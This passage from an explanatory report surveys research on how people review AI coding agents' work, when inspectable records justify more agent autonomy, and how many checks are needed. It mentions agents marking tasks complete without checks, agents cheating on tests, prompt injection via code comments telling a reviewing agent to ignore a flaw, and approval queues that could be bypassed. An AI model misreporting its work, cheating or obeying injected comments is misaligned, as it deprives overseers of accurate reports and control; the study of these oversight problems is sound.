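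In repositories with comparable agent-written and human-written pull requests, people visibly took part in about the same share of each, 30.1% and 30.8% respectively. But about a quarter of people's comments on the agent-written ones were instructions to an agent, compared with 1.6% on the human-written ones. An instruction such as a request to fix a formatting error doesn't show that anyone judged the code.

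Companies report more human review, though much of it is shallow. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, in which 82% said that developers check all or most of the AI's code by hand before merging it. However, 58% said they grasp what the code is for without following every detail, and 11% said they mainly make sure that it runs and passes its tests. Forty-five percent named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in software delivery. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and benefits from that finding.

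Some answers suggest that reviewers lack the right information. Only 18% said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how far the effects of a change could spread, and 68% said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need a closer look. A longer log wouldn't necessarily help with either problem.

In the survey, 47% of respondents said their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. While 74% said a person always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags, this check doesn't help with problems the tool misses. Only 22% said their organisations track defects that reach production, so many of the others may not know how well their reviews work.

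Reviewers may also read less carefully as they get used to agents. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests in 2025. They approved 30.1% of pull requests in their earlier reviews and 36.8% in their later ones. Their comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. Approval rates for human-written pull requests in the same repositories fell over the same months, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

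The researchers suspect habituation, but they didn't measure code quality. If the agents' code improved, more approvals would be reasonable. Better code could also explain the drop in comments, because reviewers have less to write when they find nothing wrong.

### Artifacts or logs?

If reviewers have limited attention, the form of the evidence matters. When Google (2025) launched Antigravity, it argued that scrolling through an agent's raw tool calls is tedious and that users should check the artifacts the agent produces instead. Google's *Getting Started with Antigravity IDE* lists a plan and a task list before coding, diffs during coding, and a walkthrough afterwards that explains the work and verifies the results. Users can comment on an artifact as they would on a shared document, and the agent takes the comments into account as it continues.

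Commenting on a plan has an advantage over reading a log after the run, because the developer can correct mistakes before the agent writes any code. One such mistake would be a plan for the cart that applies the coupon to only the first two items.

The objection is that artifacts mix records of the work with the agent's claims about it. The diff and the screenshots are records, but the walkthrough is the agent's own account. A user who sees them in one panel might trust the walkthrough as much as the diff.

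Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, call an agent's summary "testimony". They also count test output from the agent's own run as testimony, because nobody has independently checked it. Testimony can still be useful. In one of their tests, agents' reports revealed 19 of 24 omissions that the researchers had deliberately introduced, but a reviewer who relied only on the reports would have missed the other five.

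### Summaries that cite the log

Estes and colleagues propose a compromise, in which software extracts a short summary from the trajectory by fixed rules. The software numbers the steps and sorts them into types, such as searches, edits and test runs. It also notes exit codes and failing tests. Rules then select the items that bear on the eleven information needs described earlier. For the six-step cart run, the result might look like this:

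| Summary item | Where to check it |
|---|---|
| The shop's own tests ran after the last edit, with no failures | Step 5 |
| One test failed after the first edit | Step 4 |
| No test ran before the first edit | Steps 1 and 2 |
| A search found the receipt code, but the agent never opened it | Steps 1 to 6 |
| Agent's explanation: "The stored discount is out of date" | Step 3 |

The summary should be short enough to read beside the diff, and it should leave out secrets and anything the diff already shows.

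A summary generated by fixed rules won't include a made-up test run, as one written by a language model might. It can still misreport a real run, for example if the rules use the exit code of `pytest | tail -1`. It also doesn't show whether the tests in the first row cover the bug.

To test these summaries, Estes and colleagues plan to give reviewers real agent-written pull requests with the diff alone, the raw trajectory or the extracted summary. They will mainly measure how often reviewers approve incorrect changes, but will also record review time and whether reviewers' confidence matches the correctness of their decisions. If they measured only time and confidence, a summary could look successful even if reviewers who used it approved just as many incorrect changes.

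### What changed people's decisions in experiments

Singh and colleagues tested a similar decision in *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026). They asked 385 participants to review a set of changes and decide whether to accept a proposed revision to the code. The code was either simple or complex, and a label attributed the revision to a person or an AI. The researchers also accounted for whether the revision was correct.

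Participants accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex. The researchers found no statistical evidence that the label affected participants' decisions or changed the effect of complexity.

This is different from what reviewers say about themselves. Most of the developers surveyed by Rahman and colleagues said they initially trust AI-written pull requests less. In another survey, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), respondents rated how willing they would be to accept a change without asking for more explanation if it had passed CI. For refactoring, 146 respondents were less willing to accept the AI-generated change than the human-written one, and 21 were more willing. The question about AI always came second and specifically mentioned a human explanation, which may have exaggerated the gap.

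The experiment used small revisions, so people might treat a whole pull request from an agent differently. Other experiments give mixed results. Rahman and colleagues cite a study of 37 students by Huang and colleagues, in which participants accepted pull requests labelled as machine-written slightly less often. In a study of 28 students by Tang and colleagues, knowing that a language model had written the code changed how participants inspected and repaired it, and improved some aspects of their performance. A label may make reviewers look more carefully, but a team shouldn't count on it to stop them from approving wrong code.

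The result on complexity is a reason to limit the evidence, because reviewers have to read that too. Singh and colleagues didn't vary the amount of evidence, so their experiment can't show whether a long log has the same effect as complex code. But a small amount of relevant evidence may help. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) describes an experiment by Hanam and colleagues with 11 practitioners and students. Participants reviewed the code quickly and found more bugs with a tool that analysed what a change could affect. For the cart, such a tool might point to the receipt code, which reads the stored discount.

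### Do explanations make reviewers rely too much on an agent?

The cart's reviewer can test a specific reason, like the one about the stored discount, whereas a claim like "I carefully checked all the edge cases" only encourages them to stop looking.

The experiments with people described so far didn't compare reviews with and without an agent's explanation, so they don't show whether explanations expose more mistakes than they hide. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Perry and colleagues in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more confident that it was secure. However, they also cite medical research suggesting that people judge better when a system shows its uncertainty. The medical research supports asking agents to list known gaps, such as the old saved carts, although neither study tested code review.

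Guo and colleagues ran a more direct test, but their reviewers were language models. They removed a necessary piece of logic from each of 15 patches and tested the reviewers with and without a note describing what was missing. The note raised GPT-4.1's rejection rate from 53% to 100%, and that of Llama 3.1, a much smaller model, from 7% to 100%. An empty section in the same format didn't have this effect, so the improvement came from the content of the note.

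Those notes were all correct. For real patches, the researchers used software and a language model to organise the evidence and suggest what might be missing, but did not check the suggestions. In a set of 32 patches, GPT-4.1 then rejected 91% of the wrong ones but also 86% of the correct ones. It relied on the notes even when they were mistaken. A human reviewer who receives a long list of possible problems might do the same.

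### When extra evidence helped model reviewers

One of the patches shows why a wrong change can be hard to spot. In Django, a web framework, a filter called `isnull` should accept only True and False. An agent added a check meant to reject anything else, along with a test. The check was in the right place and looked correct, but the filter still accepted the number 1 because Python treats 1 as equal to True.

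Guo and colleagues gave six models different kinds of evidence about patches like this one. With only the diff, Llama accepted all nine of the patches in one set that left out required behaviour. The full trajectory didn't give any of the six models its best balance between rejecting wrong patches and accepting correct ones.

The researchers then compared the organised but unchecked evidence with evidence that included the benchmark's official test results. The table covers 122 patches, of which 90 were wrong and 32 were correct.

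| Reviewer | Unchecked: wrong patches rejected | Unchecked: correct patches rejected | Official tests: wrong patches rejected | Official tests: correct patches rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 (8B) | 70% | 75% | 98% | 0% |
| Qwen-2.5 (32B) | 69% | 66% | 96% | 9% |
| Qwen-2.5 (72B) | 43% | 44% | 91% | 47% |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 51% | 41% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3 (235B) | 28% | 19% | 90% | 0% |
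| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 62% | 100% | 0% |

The numbers in brackets give each model's size in billions of parameters, the values it learned in training. Bigger models weren't consistently better reviewers.

The official tests also determined which patches counted as correct, so the last two columns show what happens when a reviewer receives the answer. Guo and colleagues present them as an upper limit, but some models still made mistakes. The two that still rejected correct patches were the only two whose evidence also contained unchecked warnings. The researchers chose the format separately for each model, so this isn't a clean comparison, but the result is a reason to keep speculative warnings separate from a clear test result.

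A real reviewer doesn't have the official tests, so the researchers built an automatic system that first rejected empty patches and those that introduced certain errors. For the rest, a model wrote a new test, and the system kept the test only if it failed on the old code. If no test settled whether to accept the patch, Llama decided or abstained. The system rejected 76% of the wrong patches, but also 66% of the correct ones. Llama made 19 of the 21 wrongful rejections.

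The generated tests were weak evidence. Of the patches that failed one, 82% were wrong, compared with 74% of all patches in the set. Of the patches that passed, 30% were correct, compared with 26% of the whole set. Some tests were too strict and others too loose, like a cart test that rejects $28 but accepts any lower total.

### When a model judges the presentation

A team might ask a model to decide whether a pull request contains enough evidence, instead of whether the code is right. Dautovi and Wu built VeeReview to measure this. It looks for four kinds of work in a pull request and for a matching check on each:

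| Work | Matching check | Possible evidence for the cart | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Acceptance | The bug report, and confirmation that the total is now $27 | 4% |
| System design | System test | A test of a purchase from start to finish | 32% |
| Connections between parts | Integration test | A test that sends the total to the payment provider | 60% |
| Logic in one part | Unit test | A test of `set_quantity` | 44% |

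A language model judged the first three rows, subject to some automatic checks. A fixed rule decided the last by checking for changed code and a related test file. Not every row applies to every change. The cart fix, for example, may need only the first and last.

Dautovi and Wu compared 1,454 agent-written pull requests with human-written ones from the same repositories. VeeReview found that agents left work without a visible check less often than humans did, contrary to Dautovi and Wu's prediction. This held for all four kinds of check, with differences of 3.3 to 13.3 percentage points, though the difference for integration tests was not statistically significant.

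Part of the agents' advantage came from what their pull requests contained. Agents linked to an issue in 29.7% of pull requests, compared with 11.6% for people, and included tests in 32.5%, compared with 23.7%. When Dautovi and Wu adjusted for issue links, tests and size, the differences between agents and people in how often work had a matching check shrank by 34% to 60%. For unit tests, the remaining difference could have been zero.

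The adjustment removed more than differences in presentation, because adding a test is real work. But a link to the bug report doesn't make the cart's total correct. Dautovi and Wu conclude that a model's judgment of such evidence partly reflects how a pull request is presented. An agent's pull request with a tidy description and an issue link could therefore score higher than one from a person who tested the same fix carefully but described it in one sentence.

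VeeReview also failed the standard Dautovi and Wu had set before the study, which was at least 80% agreement with human labels for each kind of work. The highest agreement was 60%. The labels covered only 25 pull requests, and the two people who assigned them agreed weakly with each other, so the low figures may partly reflect how hard it is, even for people, to define sufficient evidence.

The model's judgments were also unstable. When VeeReview scored 19 pull requests three times under identical conditions, only five received the same overall score each time. In a separate comparison, the model's decisions on the first three kinds of work changed in 26% to 39% of repeat runs, while the fixed rule's decisions never changed. The rule isn't necessarily more accurate, because it can count an existing `test_cart.py` as a match even if nothing in that file changes the quantity. A stronger model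 than the study's Qwen3 32B might do better, but a team would have to compare its scores with human decisions before relying on them.

### Should agents replace human reviewers?

Monperrus (2026) argues in *The End of Code Review* that projects should stop requiring people to review most changes. According to the paper, people reading a diff struggle to find subtle errors in hundreds of plausible lines, so their approval becomes a formality. They also can't keep up with the amount of code that agents write. A reviewing agent can examine the whole file, its history and its tests, then correct a problem and rerun the tests. Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code.

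The evidence above partly supports the case against human review. Many of LeadDev's respondents don't understand every detail of the code they review, and Singh and colleagues found that complexity leads people to accept wrong revisions. But weak human review doesn't show that agents review better. Monperrus's essay reports no new experiment, and much of its evidence concerns agents' ability to solve benchmark tasks, some of which accept wrong patches as solutions.

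Direct evidence on agents that review code is less favourable. Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026) describes a pipeline in which one agent wrote code, another reviewed it and a third addressed the comments. The reviewer found legitimate issues, but the average benchmark score didn't change significantly. Estes and colleagues cite a study of 1.02 million reviewed pull requests in which agents sometimes sped up decisions without improving review quality.

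Human reviewers also do more than look for defects. In 278,790 review conversations that Estes and colleagues cite, over 95% of agents' comments concerned defects or improvements to the code, while people also discussed testing and helped one another understand the change. Monperrus suggests that agents could explain changes on demand and that teams could share knowledge through pair programming and mentoring. But an agent's explanation would be another claim to check, and pair programming and mentoring also take people's time.

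Agents that review code may miss the same mistakes as the agent that wrote it. Monperrus recommends several independent agents, possibly based on different models, and wants them to say when they are unsure. Using different models could catch a coding mistake that one model tends to make, but it would help less if every agent received the same vague request about the coupon. A reviewing agent could instead start from the shop's written coupon rule, without the coding agent's explanation, and run its own checks on the code.

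Someone could also manipulate a reviewing agent through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in the code, such as a comment telling the agent to ignore a security flaw. Monperrus acknowledges that no defence fully solves this problem. Estes and colleagues cite research in which ordinary instructions also affected model reviewers, whose decisions shifted with the stated approval policy or the wording of the prompt.

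It is also unclear who would be responsible for a bad change. LeadDev asked who is accountable when one agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. In response, 48% named the person who requested the change and 14% named the person who approved it. In the cart example, the first answer would mean that the shop's developer is responsible for wrong totals in old saved carts, even if neither agent had mentioned those carts to her.

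Osmani considers review the most valuable skill in software now, but he also uses agents to sort through incoming pull requests. He would decide how much review a change needs by asking what happens if it breaks, how long the code will last and how many people have to understand it. A developer working alone on a new project with no users could rely mostly on tests. Monperrus and Osmani both want people to concentrate on the riskier changes, and differ mainly on how much human attention the rest should get.

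Some companies already skip human review for changes they consider safe, as Vercel does with its automatic classifier. CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that most of the company's low-risk, low-impact changes ship without human review. The company tracks the defects each engineer introduces. If an engineer ships risky changes without requesting review, a person reviews their changes until their record improves. Gill would send changes to payments, permissions or database structure to an engineer who owns that area, whoever wrote the code. Kerner's article gives no figures for how many defects have reached CodeRabbit's customers under this policy.

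## When does an inspectable record justify more autonomy?

Suppose the cart fix and the agent's next 20 fixes for the shop all worked. The developer has logs, tests and screenshots for all 21. She is tired of approving each change and is thinking of letting the agent merge its own fixes.

### Five levels of autonomy

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, describe autonomy by the role it leaves to the user. Here is how the cart fix might go at each level:

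| User's role | The cart fix |
|---|---|
| Operator | The developer finds the bug and plans the fix. The agent suggests a line of code when she asks. |
| Collaborator | They share the plan and the work. She can take over the agent's part at any time. |
| Consultant | The agent leads, but asks her whether the coupon covers every item. |
| Approver | The agent works alone and stops only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants to merge. |
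| Observer | The agent fixes, merges and releases. She can read its log or switch it off. |

Such scales are older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses the same five levels to sort companies' own agents by risk, and traces those levels to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for remote-controlled undersea vehicles.

Feng and colleagues treat the level of autonomy as a design decision separate from the agent's capability, so a better model doesn't automatically call for more autonomy. A very capable agent can ask permission before every step, and a weaker one can work alone on a simple task. They think the risks of the observer level may outweigh its benefits in most cases, but that it may be justified in a closed environment, where the agent's actions can't affect the outside world.

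### Calibrated trust

An autonomy level determines what the agent may do, but not whether anyone should rely on the result. Researchers studied that question for autopilots and factory controls long before coding agents existed. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour that may follow from trust, but it also depends on workload and time pressure, so an overworked developer may rely on an agent she doesn't particularly trust.

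Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew trusted a faulty navigation system for 24 hours while the ship drifted off course and ran aground. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite mistake and rejected automatic controls that could have helped them. Most reviewers surveyed by Rahman and colleagues reported lower trust in AI-written changes, which is calibrated only if those changes are less reliable.

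Trust can also be too general. The developer might instead trust the agent with button labels but not with payments, which Lee and See call functional specificity, and she might reconsider after a model update, which they call temporal specificity. They argue that both make trust more likely to match what a particular part of the system can do at a particular time.

Autonomy and trust can come apart, as these four cases show:

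| Case | Autonomy | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| The agent works freely in a sealed copy of the shop, and the developer checks every result. | High | Low |
| The agent asks before each command, and the developer approves without reading. | Low | High, or she is too tired to check |
| The agent can't write files, and the developer reads every change it proposes. | Low | Low |
| The agent merges its own corrections to button labels, and nobody reads them. | High | High |

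The third case is close to what some developers do. In interviews for *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), one developer said he took away an agent's permission to write files after it repeatedly made changes he didn't intend. Another insisted on reviewing each change separately.

Unread approvals are the most deceptive case, because an auditor would find a person's approval beside every command and could conclude that the agent had been closely controlled. The agent in the sealed copy can do much less damage, even though it has far more freedom.

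### The argument from records to autonomy

The case for letting an agent do more as its record grows has three steps:

1. People should rely on an agent only as far as the evidence of its reliability allows.
2. Inspectable work supplies such evidence.
3. An agent's autonomy may therefore grow as its record of good work grows.

Several recent designs follow this reasoning, including *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system in which agents help run scientific computing jobs. Its stated principle is "Autonomy must follow evidence". Its agents can read data and edit files in the user's own workflow and data directories without asking, but they need approval to submit any job. The designers would let an agent resubmit a repaired job unattended only after evidence that it can do so reliably without human correction. This permission would cover one type of action, which is the kind of specificity Lee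 and See recommend.

Khan and K S (2026), in *Soei*, propose levels of autonomy that an agent earns by meeting evidence requirements and can lose, for example after a model upgrade. They haven't tested these requirements. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) also argues that current evidence must continue to justify an agent's authority. It notes that agents don't respond to career and reputation incentives in the same way human employees do.

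The idea that reliance should follow evidence is hard to dispute. The argument is weaker where it treats inspectable work as evidence of reliability, because work can be inspectable without anyone inspecting it.

### When nobody acts on the record

Khan and K S examined 45 real coding-agent sessions from April to October 2026. They estimate that 23.4% of the episodes in which an agent edited code ended without any independent verification after the last edit. The agents also marked 322 to-do items as complete after editing, 186 of them (57.8%) without any check between the edit and the mark. The logs of these sessions could be complete and still contain no evidence that the work was right.

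Sometimes the record contains evidence that the work is wrong. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) studied 300 failed requests to coding agents. In at least 43 of them (14.3%), the agent's output showed a failure in a test that its work later failed in grading. That test was still failing the last time it appeared in the output, so anyone who read the output could have caught the problem.

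An unread record, however long, can't show that an agent is reliable. If the shop's developer kept a year of logs without reading them, she would have no more reason to trust the agent than she had at the start, though an auditor could still use the logs after an incident.

The same applies to a record of approvals. *Hedwig* (2026) presents a coding agent that adjusts its autonomy to the developer's decisions and feedback, asking less often about familiar work and more often about unfamiliar work. Its designers had surveyed 21 engineers, who found it frustrating to set the right level of autonomy themselves. But if a developer approves actions without reading them, such an agent could gain autonomy from those approvals.

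### What 203 developers say they check

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 users of coding agents how they review code and how they approve actions such as running commands, reading secret files and connecting to outside services. Any of these actions can happen without appearing in the diff.

Just over half of the developers said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these careful reviewers, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Across all respondents, 21% often approved access to secrets or other sensitive files without close review, and 36% did so for internet access and connected tools.

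Developers who gave agents more autonomy didn't seem to compensate with more scrutiny. Wu and colleagues compared autonomy in 11 activities, such as planning and testing, with approval habits for seven types of action. In 48 of the 77 combinations, developers who gave agents more autonomy also approved actions without close review more often. They found no significant link between autonomy and the use of safeguards. Only 20% of respondents logged or audited what their agents did.

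Developers who knew about the dangers didn't review more closely either. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after accounting for how often and how long people had used agents.

Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in autonomy, and differences between activities only 2.1%. An agent's autonomy may therefore depend more on the developer than on the activity. But most of the variation remained unexplained, and some of it may come from developers treating particular activities differently.

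The answers are self-reports from one point in time, so they can't show that autonomy causes carelessness. Approving a familiar, harmless command at a glance can also be sensible. Developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action, including destructive commands, without checking them closely.

Wu and colleagues also asked what would make developers willing to grant more autonomy. They sorted 175 answers into four groups, and an answer could belong to more than one:

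| Developers wanted agents to be | Share of answers | For the cart, this could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 66% | The fix gives the right total. |
| Observable | 35% | The log lists every command. |
| Bounded | 34% | The agent can't open the payment key. |
| Reversible | 19% | The shop can restore the old carts. |

Developers asked for at least one of the last three in 59% of the answers. A record makes an agent observable, and a well-checked record can show that the agent is reliable. But a record can't keep the agent away from the payment key or restore a deleted cart.

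### Approvals and interruptions in practice

Usage data avoids the problem of faulty memory. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. Among those with around 750 sessions, it was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.)

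Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each step in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and intervene when something goes wrong. The Decoder reads the same figures less favourably, stressing that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so part of the rise in automatic approval may come from people learning to change the setting.

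People interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or a correction in 32% of cases, and because it was slow, stuck or doing too much in another 17%. Stopping a dangerous action wasn't among the five most common reasons, although some of the corrections may have stopped one. Higher interruption rates are therefore only weak evidence that experienced users are watching for harm.

In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provided more direct evidence on manual approval. It reports that users approved 97% of requests for permission to act but rejected 39% of plans. The high approval rate could simply mean that most requests were harmless, so Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command.

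Only 143 of 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%) and would have let the other 116 through.

This is a company's study of its own product. The testers worked in a test environment, so they had less to lose than developers working on their own code. Even so, the result is a serious problem for anyone who counts a click on "approve" as evidence that someone checked.

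On 14 August, Anthropic replaced manual approval with the classifier as the default for new sessions on several of its plans. This gave agents more autonomy. Anthropic argued that the classifier was a better safeguard than the human check it replaced, a justification that had little to do with any agent's track record. It still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

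### Steps that a record can't undo

Unlike a log, the classifier and the permission request can stop a command before it runs. If the agent sends the shop's payment key to a stranger, the log may help the shop find out, but the stranger will still have the key.

Irreversible actions seem to be a small share of what agents do. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of nearly a million tool calls through its public API were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude judged each call on its own, without seeing what happened afterwards. At that rate, an agent making 1,000 calls a day would take about eight irreversible actions daily.

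*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) therefore proposes basing permissions on the task as well as the agent's reputation. Agents could have standing permission for routine, low-stakes work whose effects are easy to reverse. For high-stakes work, permissions would depend on the risk. The system would keep checking whether each permission was still justified and automatically withdraw it if not.

An approval step also has to work in practice. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a queue meant to hold an agent's proposed actions until a person approved or rejected them. An audit found ways to bypass it, as some scripts kept running when a required component was missing and some commands ran without the validation the queue was supposed to enforce. The shop's developer could test her own approval step by having the agent attempt something harmless but forbidden.

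Giving the agent no way to take the dangerous step is safer still. A sandbox is an environment that cuts an agent off from everything it doesn't need. If the sandbox contains no payment key and no route to the internet, the developer doesn't have to decide whether to trust the agent with either. The drawback is that someone has to configure each new capability, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

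### New tasks and new models

Even when someone has carefully checked the record of an agent's past work, how well it predicts future work depends on how similar the new tasks are to the recorded ones. For example, an agent's twenty-one correct fixes to the shop's pages are weak evidence that it can migrate a database correctly.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem for tests of dangerous AI capabilities. A "clean sheet" is a record in which the agent failed every attempt at every step of a dangerous task. To use it as a safety guarantee, people must assume that the agent's chance of success at each step is no higher in real use than it was in the test, whatever has happened before, and the test can't check that assumption.

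Even if the assumption holds, the same record can support very different conclusions. In one of the paper's examples, the dangerous task has four steps, and the agent failed all ten attempts at each. The aim is to keep the chance of the agent completing the whole task at 1% or less. The record supports up to 169 further attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if the agent keeps its progress after each failure. A record from runs that each started with a fresh copy of the shop's code may likewise be a poor guide to an agent that keeps its files and notes between runs.

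The same question arises when the model changes. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) cites research showing that agents can become more capable without becoming comparably more reliable. In Gray Swan's tests, however, Claude Opus 5.5 cheated much less often than Claude Opus 5. A team that carried over its level of trust from the older model would have trusted the new one too little, which is the safer mistake.

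Feng and colleagues propose certificates that cap an agent's level of autonomy. A certificate would lapse if the model, the tools or the environment changed, but renewal could be quicker after a minor update. The shop could apply the same rule to its own permissions.

### How many checks are enough?

Suppose the developer will let the agent merge small fixes once she is confident that fewer than 1% of them are wrong. She picks finished fixes at random and checks each one thoroughly. If exactly 1% were wrong, each check would have a 99% chance of finding no error, and *n* checks in a row would find none with a probability of 0.99 to the power of *n*. She wants that probability to be no more than 5%:

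```
0.99^n ≤ 0.05
n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) = 298.07
```

She therefore needs 299 checks without an error. The "rule of three" approximates the limit by dividing three by the number of clean checks, so 300 clean checks give a limit of 1%. *ANI-Gamut* (2026) uses this rule to plan tests of agents that operate computer networks, and concludes that claiming less than 1% damage requires a few hundred clean runs for each condition tested. To make the same claim separately for page fixes, shipping rules and payments, the shop would need 299 clean checks for each.

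The 95% confidence means that if 1% or more of the agent's fixes were wrong, the developer would get 299 clean checks at most one time in 20. A plan that allows one error needs 473 checks.

The developer's 21 good fixes look like weak evidence by comparison. Even if she had checked each one thoroughly, they would rule out only error rates above about 13%.

The calculation also depends on several conditions, any of which the shop could easily break:

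| Condition | How the shop could break it |
|---|---|
| She selects at random from the kind of work the agent will do alone. | She checks only the short diffs. |
| One error doesn't make another more likely. | Fifty of the fixes rest on the same reading of the coupon rule. |
| The agent stays the same. | The model changes after check 200. |
| Her check finds every error. | She reruns the agent's own tests, which share its misunderstanding. |
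| Every error counts. | She leaves out a wrong fix because the agent later corrected it. |
| The agent can't tell which fixes she will check. | She announces her selection before the work starts. |

She can adjust the limit for errors her check misses. If her check finds only half of all errors, 299 clean results support a limit of 2% instead of 1%. If it finds only 13.6%, the rate at which Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands, the limit is about 7%.

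The developer would also need 15 months to collect 299 checks if the agent makes 20 small fixes a month, and the shop would probably have changed models by then. A 5% limit requires only 59 checks, or about three months. Whether 5% is low enough depends on what happens when a fix is wrong.

### Why reversible changes need less evidence

Reviewing a change is worth the effort if it costs less than the errors it would prevent. If a review would catch any error, the highest error rate at which the shop can reasonably skip it is:

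```
tolerable error rate = cost of one review / cost of one error
```

Suppose a review takes $30 of the developer's time. With invented costs for the errors, the formula gives these limits:

| Change | Cost of one error | Tolerable error rate | Clean checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New wording on a button | $300 | 10% | 29 |
| A discount fix the shop can revert, with refunds | $3,000 | 1% | 299 |
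| A script that rewrites every saved cart, with a tested backup | $3,000 | 1% | 299 |
| The same script without a backup | $300,000 | 0.01% | 29,956 |

The backup reduces the evidence needed by a factor of about 100, although it doesn't make the script any more likely to be right. Many teams will find it simpler to make mistakes easy to undo than to prove that the agent almost never makes them. Limiting what the agent can reach also reduces the evidence needed. If the script can change only 100 carts before someone looks at the result, an error does far less damage.

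A small shop will never run 299 scripts of this kind, so it can't build a track record for them, and a person should review each one. The formula is also unsuitable for harm that money can't repair, such as a leak of customers' home addresses. For such actions, the shop should keep an effective approval step or make the action impossible.

For button wording, 29 clean checks might be enough to let the agent merge on its own. The developer should still check some of the merged changes, because the error rate could rise. Suppose she checks one in five, and a model update raises the rate to 10%. On average, she would find the first error after ten checks. By then the agent would have merged about 50 changes, about five of them wrong. She could probably tolerate five badly worded buttons. If the changes affected prices, she would do better to check every one for a while after each update.
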